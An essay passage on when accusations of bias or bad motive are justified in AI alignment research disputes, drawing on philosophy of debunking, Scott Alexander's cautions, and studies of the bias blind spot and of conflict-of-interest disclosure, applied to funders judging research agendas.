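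Sometimes the cause a critic names for a belief is also evidence for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, asks why he believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a critic might tell Ines that she only trusts mathematics because she has spent ten years watching it solve problems. She could agree, and reply that this experience is some evidence that mathematics does solve problems. The critic could still fairly ask how far that evidence extends to AI.

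One can also debunk a consensus without accusing anyone of bias. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and most philosophers think this refutes the view that only pleasure matters, because a life in the machine would be missing something. Kahane reports the philosopher Tim Mulgan's reply that many undergraduates don't find the example convincing, and few of them go on to graduate school in philosophy. The consensus may therefore be due more to who becomes a philosopher than to any truth about pleasure. The same doubt applies to agreement among theorists, or among prosaic researchers, about the value of their own field.

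### What it takes to call someone biased

People often cite bias as a reason to ignore those who disagree with them. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks what people would need to know to do this reasonably and examines four ways they might try.

The crudest argument that an opponent is biased is that I am right, so she is wrong, and since she is as clever and well informed as I am, bias must explain her mistake. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it would let anyone dismiss every opponent, including people who know far more, and never change their mind. The argument is better when the evidence is overwhelming. Members of the Flat Earth Society, for example, have seen photographs of the Earth from space, so something has presumably gone wrong in their thinking. Nobody in the alignment dispute has evidence that strong for or against moonshots.

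Another approach is to argue that I know I am unbiased, so the other side must be biased. The philosopher Richard Fumerton says something like this about his colleagues, and admits that it risks making him sound like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne thinks most people reason this way without admitting it, and that psychology gives them good grounds to stop. People see far more bias in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. They judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward, where a biased opinion feels just like an unbiased one. When psychologists gave participants detailed reports of what other people had been thinking, the participants believed the reports but still thought those people were more biased than themselves.

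Ballantyne compares this to flying a small plane at high altitude. A pilot short of oxygen reasons badly but feels fine, so a pilot who knows she might be short of oxygen shouldn't trust her fuel calculations just because they seem right. She needs an oxygen detector, but there is no good equivalent for bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first opinion, but people who try hard to think of opposing arguments may end up more certain that they were right.

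The most respectable way to argue that an opponent is biased is to name something that tends to bias people and show that it applies to the opponent. Ballantyne borrows the example of a father at a school music contest who thinks his son Aksel played best. Fathers are poor judges of their own children, so the rest of the audience can reasonably discount his opinion. But if he judges such contests for a living and has trained himself to be fair to his own students, it is no longer clear that they should discount it. A critic who argues this way needs good reason to think that the factor distorts judgments of this kind, that it applies to this person, and that nothing offsets it. The critic must also have looked properly for offsetting factors, which people seldom do for their opponents.

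A theorist who wants to dismiss the engineer's low opinion of agent foundations because an AI company pays her should have some evidence that company salaries affect opinions of agent foundations in particular. He should also find out whether she held the same view before she joined, or has criticized her employer on other matters. A critic who attributes Ngo's enthusiasm to taste also needs evidence, and should first account for the five years in which Ngo was dismissive of the field. In Ines's case, the critic needs evidence that liking proofs distorts estimates of their usefulness, and nobody has yet run an experiment on that.

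Even a critic who manages all this may be open to the same accusation. The theorist who complains about the engineer's salary has a career that depends on people valuing theory, and the engineer who complains about Ines's love of proofs may love running experiments. Ballantyne warns that in such cases the strategy will "explode in our hands", because it gives each critic as much reason to doubt himself as to doubt his opponent.

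He concludes that people should be less confident in their controversial views, since they can't explain away disagreement as often as they would like. Thomas Kelly, who views accusations of bias more favorably, argues in *Bias Defended* that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist skeptical pressure from disagreement. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether she is biased.

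Ballantyne's standard may be too strict for a funder, though. He asks when people have reason to conclude that somebody is biased, but a funder can discount an opinion without reaching that conclusion. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the researcher in the table has no relevant motive and that he has some motive to endorse. Averaging the endorsement rates for those two cases gives 85% for good agendas and 40% for poor ones, so his endorsement raises her estimate that the agenda is good from 10% to 19%. She does need a rough idea of how strong the effect of motive is, which tests of motive might eventually provide, and the honesty to apply the same discount to researchers she agrees with.

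### When the argument is itself a judgment

If a funder discounts everybody's testimony, she still has her starting estimate and the direct arguments about the agendas. Some of those arguments are substantial, and she can assess them without knowing anyone's motives. For example, human raters can't reliably reward good answers they are unable to recognize, which is a problem for RLHF. She can also ask what in a neural network would correspond to the axioms PrudentBot reasons from.

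For a moonshot, however, the direct arguments soon depend on judgment calls, such as whether a simple theory of intelligence probably exists, or whether an obstacle that has stopped researchers for ten years will stop them for another ten. Telling the funder to ignore the researcher and examine the argument isn't much help if the argument is largely the researcher's sense of what is promising. Kahane makes the same point about ethics. Debunking matters most for beliefs that rest only on an intuition, because they have no other support if somebody discredits the intuition.

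This is a good objection, and it means motives matter more for judging agent foundations than for judging whether RLHF improves today's chatbots. It doesn't favor the skeptics, because their view that agent foundations will fail is also a judgment.

Ignoring all judgments that people can't fully explain would also be wasteful. A strong chess player can often see that a position is good before she can say why, and a researcher who has spent years on a problem may have a similar sense of where progress is possible. There is more reason to trust chess players, because they find out within hours whether they were right. But even the partly motivated researcher's endorsement in the table raised the estimate from 10% to 14%, and a funder who treats every enthusiast as someone who would endorse anything loses that information.

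Kahane adds that once somebody has debunked an intuition, it is normally pointless to look for another justification of the same belief, because the intuition was the reason to think the belief might be true. Research is different because a funder can want to know whether an agenda is promising without believing that it is. If success would be valuable enough, a small chance of it justifies some effort to find out, and the funder's starting estimate already included that chance before Ines said anything.

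Motive also matters because a grant pays for work that nobody has done yet. Over five years, Ines will often have to choose between a question that would help with alignment and one that would make a beautiful paper, and the funder won't be there when she chooses. If enjoyment drives her, the funder can expect more beautiful papers and less help with alignment. Predicting her behavior from her motive is not a fallacy, because it doesn't involve judging whether her theorems are true or her opinions reliable. The prediction could be a good reason to refuse her the money even if agent foundations is the best agenda in the field.

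## When is it useful to raise the charge, and what works better?

A funder who suspects that Ines overrates agent foundations can discount her opinion without telling anyone. Publicly accusing her of bias is a separate decision, because others will react to the accusation and may copy it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander advised against most accusations of this kind in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019).

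Alexander's first objection is that a critic can find a bias behind any position. He is a well-off straight white man, so a liberal could attribute his opinions to conservative bias. He is also a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a conservative could attribute them to liberal bias. Similarly, a critic could suspect Christiano of loving elegant proofs, because he co-wrote the paper on Löbian cooperation, or of serving a company, because he worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

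People also choose badly which biases to point out, because they notice the ones that work against their own side. Alexander mentions an experiment in which pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers watched a video about the conflict that was meant to be neutral, and each side thought it favored the other. A theorist with the same tendency would be very aware that salaries at AI companies could bias other researchers, but would rarely wonder whether the appeal of a beautiful proof was biasing their own choices.

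It is also unclear whether people with a stake deserve less trust or more. In an argument about teachers' pay, a teacher has more to gain than a plumber but also knows more about teaching. Alexander's most extreme example is a Jew arguing with King Edward about whether to expel the Jews from England. It would be perverse to discount the Jew's opinion because he has more at stake. Alexander found no clear principle for telling these cases apart. A theorist similarly has a career at stake but has also read the papers.

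Alexander's last objection is that the accused can do nothing useful with the charge. When someone suggests that he holds an opinion only because of the liberal Jewish environment he grew up in, he examines the opinion and it still seems right. He can drop it anyway, keep it and feel guilty, or make the same charge in return, but none of these would show whether the opinion is true.

As an improvement, one of his readers suggested naming something the other person may have missed and saying where to find it. Telling Ines that she only likes theory because she enjoys proofs gives her nothing to read. A critic could instead say that logicians often know little about policy, and show her how many meetings companies had with the European Commission.

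### Which of the five charges pass?

Alexander allows several exceptions. It is fair to point out a bias if it is surprising news, such as that a drug's manufacturer ran the study showing that the drug works. It's also fair if someone can put a number on the bias, or if there is an unbiased source to turn to instead. Here is how the five charges do on those three tests:

| Charge | Is it news? | Does anyone have numbers? | Is there a less biased source? |
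|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual appeal | Rarely, since some theorists say it themselves | No | Hardly, since most people who can judge the proofs like proofs |
| Escape | Sometimes, to the person accused | No | Not obviously, since campaigners have a stake too |
| Company incentives | Yes, if it reveals a specific fact | Partly, for salaries and shares | Yes, for tests of a company's models |
| Status-quo bias | Rarely | Yes in general, but not for alignment funders | No |
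| Dislike of long odds | Rarely | Not yet | No |

Only the charge about company incentives is useful to raise, and only for narrow claims. OpenAI employees already know who they work for, but people who heard DeepMind's researchers play down the risk of extinction would have learned something from knowing what the company's communications staff were advising. If a company reports that its model passed a safety test, readers can look for a test by an outside group such as METR. An outside evaluator is much less help in deciding whether an engineer is wrong about agent foundations.

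The charge about long odds could be useful to raise if funders published their projects' results. Suppose a foundation says it backs moonshots, and 95 of its last 100 projects delivered what the applicants promised. Those projects can't have had a 1% chance of success. The foundation may have good reasons for its choices, but critics could discuss its success rate instead of guessing whether its staff are afraid of failure.

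Alexander's other two exceptions depend on the setting, so any of the five charges could qualify. He would listen if a trusted friend privately raised a possible bias, and he thinks people should always watch for their own biases.

### How well do people see their own biases?

Research on the bias blind spot gives reason to doubt Alexander's view that people with any self-awareness have probably allowed for their own biases already. In one of the studies in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross had students compare themselves with their peers on various traits, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, and asked how accurate the ratings had been. Of the students who had rated themselves above average, about a quarter accepted that they had been too generous, 63% said their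 ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

Intelligence doesn't seem to help people recognize their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) asked people about classic reasoning errors and found that most considered themselves less prone to them than others. This blind spot was at least as large in people with higher cognitive ability, and possibly slightly larger. People without it were no better at avoiding the errors.

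This is consistent with *Bayesian or biased?*, in which analytic thinkers did better on political questions, because people can reason better than most and still misjudge how well they reason. But it suggests that a clever researcher's assurance that she has checked herself for bias is no more reliable than anyone else's.

Alexander suspects that he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads more communist books and looks for good communist arguments. This practice doesn't depend much on introspection. Records can help too. When Ngo went back to an old post about the alignment community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified to see how sycophantic he had been.

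Another of Alexander's readers proposed a test that doesn't require introspection. People who always think scandals on their own side are trivial and scandals on the other side are outrageous shouldn't trust their judgment of harder questions. A prosaic alignment researcher could try this by comparing what she wrote about her own camp's last failed prediction with what she wrote about MIRI's.

### The case for discussing motives

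In 2017, Soares, of MIRI, argued that being able to expect good intentions from one another is an extremely valuable public good, and that attacks on people's intentions destroy it. He believed that in small, high-trust communities, almost everyone is almost always trying to do what they think is good.

In *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, Hoffman replied that people can systematically mislead others without intending to. For example, a company might try out many versions of an advertisement and keep whichever attracts the most customers, without asking why it works. This procedure doesn't favor true statements, so the company will probably end up making false ones even though nobody decided to lie. Hoffman was writing about effective altruist organizations, but the description also fits Wentworth's imaginary chief executive well, since he adopts whichever safety theory lets him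 keep racing. Hoffman concluded that a community that defends itself only when the evidence is unambiguous is vulnerable to this behavior and should expect more of it.

Ngo thinks this happened to AI alignment. He blames strong norms of charity and an extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people for preventing common knowledge of who was engaged in motivated reasoning or simply lying. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose 20 researchers each doubt a company's reasons for calling a product alignment research, but each thinks the other 19 accept them, and nobody wants to be the only one to object. A single public objection could show them all that someone shares their doubts, while private conversations might leave most of them believing they were alone.

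Ngo and Alexander disagree about when and how to raise a charge of bias. A private conversation between friends may correct one researcher's bias, but it doesn't warn anyone else. When the evidence of bias is weak, Alexander would usually stick to the argument itself, while Ngo says he has partly set aside the norm of accepting people's stated motives because following it strictly worked out so badly.

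Which policy is better depends on how common the problem is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 5 researchers in 100 misuse safety arguments, and critics accuse 80% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. The critics would be right about 4 people and wrong about 9 or 10. These accusations are justified only if missing an offender does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as accusing an innocent person. If Soares is right about small communities and only 1 researcher in 100 is an offender, the required ratio rises to about 12. One of Hoffman's readers similarly suggested that people might do best to suspect three times as many bad actors as there are, since being swindled can be ruinous.

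Missing an offender does the most harm when the offender has power. Ngo says that alignment researchers think about their impact more earnestly than any other community of their size. But if the head of an AI company gives false reasons for speeding up, the consequences could be enormous, so it may be reasonable to suspect a chief executive in a way that would be unfair to a junior researcher. A charge against an executive is also the most likely to meet Alexander's conditions, because the executive's plans and shareholdings can be new information to readers.

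For most purposes, though, the two sides could accept the same criticism. Alexander doesn't object to attacking a bad argument in public, and for the 20 researchers that would probably be enough. Hoffman doesn't claim to know what people are feeling, and in the comments on his post he asked for public standards of conduct, not of states of mind. A critic could point out that people used the overhang argument to defend speeding up one input to AI after another. That is a reason to distrust the next such argument, whether its proponents are insincere or careless.

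A commenter who had practiced criminal law thought this gave up too much, because someone who makes a bad argument may or may not know it is a fallacy, and only someone who doesn't know is worth talking to. That is a good reason to form an opinion about a person's motives, but it doesn't require sharing that opinion.

Hoffman's experience shows the drawbacks of both accusing people of bad faith and writing more mildly. One commenter on *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* observed that such accusations are attractive because people can make them on little evidence, and asked whether Hoffman had met the standard of evidence he asked of others. He apparently admitted that he hadn't. Another reader said they most easily remembered his previous post for comparing charities to a confidence game, although much of the rest was quite good. But Hoffman complained that his earlier, milder posts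 had drawn little public support, so he saw little appeal in returning to that style.

### How readers took Wentworth's essay

Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, his essay on streetlighting, on LessWrong, a forum that asks its members each year to reassess older posts. According to the *voting results for the 2024 review*, 363 people voted in the round that covered it. In written reviews of the essay, members disagreed sharply about whether his speculation about other researchers was useful.

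One reviewer of Wentworth's essay objected to "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents fail to agree, calling it by far their least favorite kind of post. A reviewer who gave the essay −4 points called it unhelpful on balance and wrote that 80% of it read like a complaint that other researchers didn't share Wentworth's taste for physics-like approaches. This reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people on a well-known training program.

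Another reviewer paid the essay little attention when it came out but found many parts insightful on rereading, including the account of how researchers flinch away from hard problems. They gave it +4 and no higher because they thought people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity and taste, if these are well enough developed, without directly trying to solve the problem.

Both reactions make sense. The account of flinching is poor evidence about other people, since nobody can observe what a colleague thinks in the few seconds after meeting a difficulty. But a researcher can use it on herself. The next time she gets stuck, she can watch for the moment when she sees no way to start and turns to something easier. The charge that she follows company incentives doesn't identify a moment to watch for.

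Wentworth made the first use more likely by telling the researchers he was describing that they weren't his intended audience. If they defended their work in the comments, he would send them to argue under other posts. This was sensible, because answering every defense would have taken hundreds of pages. But it left the researchers in the position Alexander describes, where they were given an explanation of their error and couldn't respond to it there.

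### Considering the opposite

Some remedies for bias don't require accusing anyone of it. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People given no special instructions found the study that agreed with them more convincing and came away with more extreme views. Asking people to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no real difference. The bias disappeared among people told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

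Accusing Ines of bias, like telling her to be objective, doesn't help her see what to do differently. A grant form could include a more specific question for reviewers, such as whether they would give the same score to a proposal from the other camp with equally good methods.

The instruction may remove some sound reasoning along with the bias, because a reader who already has good evidence for a conclusion can reasonably doubt the methods of a study that contradicts it. The experiment was also short and dealt with only two studies, which is very different from reconsidering an agenda after ten years. People who struggle to think of opposing arguments can end up more confident, so it's probably better to ask a researcher for two good reasons why her agenda might fail than for ten.

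### Disclosure can backfire

Disclosing interests can make the effects of bias worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly, using advice from people who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Those paid for high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were worse than without disclosure.

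The researchers suggested two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel that a warning entitles them to exaggerate. Suppose an adviser believes an agenda has a 5% chance of success but tells a funder 7% because he owns shares that would benefit. If he has to disclose the shares, he might say 10%. A funder who then takes off a fifth ends up at 8%, which is further from the adviser's honest opinion than the original 7%.

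Results from an experiment with coins in a jar may not apply to research agendas, and a researcher who has to face the same funder for years has more reason to be careful. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein also found, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), that having to disclose conflicts of interest led many advisers to avoid them when they had the choice. Disclosure may therefore work better for interests people can give up, such as shares, than for a salary they depend on.

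Disclosure would also affect the two camps unequally. Disclosure forms can cover salaries, shares and consulting fees, which mostly concern people connected with AI companies, but they can't easily measure how much someone enjoys proofs. A funder who read only the forms would discount the engineer's opinion and take Ines's at face value.

### Reviewers with no stake

A funder could avoid both biases by asking people who have nothing to gain, but these people usually know less. In the earlier example, a researcher with some motive to endorse an agenda still raised a funder's estimate that it was good from 10% to 14%. A neutral outsider who endorses 55% of good agendas and 45% of poor ones would raise the estimate only to 12%.

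In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found a similar trade-off in real grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health. She concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Overall, their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt, so replacing them with impartial reviewers could have led to worse decisions. Boudreau and colleagues, by contrast, found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so a funder can't assume that insiders will be too generous.

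Outsiders can still answer some questions. A logician with no interest in AI can check a theorem, and a statistician can say whether an evaluation tested enough cases, but neither can say whether the work will help align a superhuman system. A funder has to rely on people with a stake for that judgment. The funder could ask a theorist and a skeptic to each review a proposal and answer the other's strongest objection, then have an outsider judge whether the answers address the objections.
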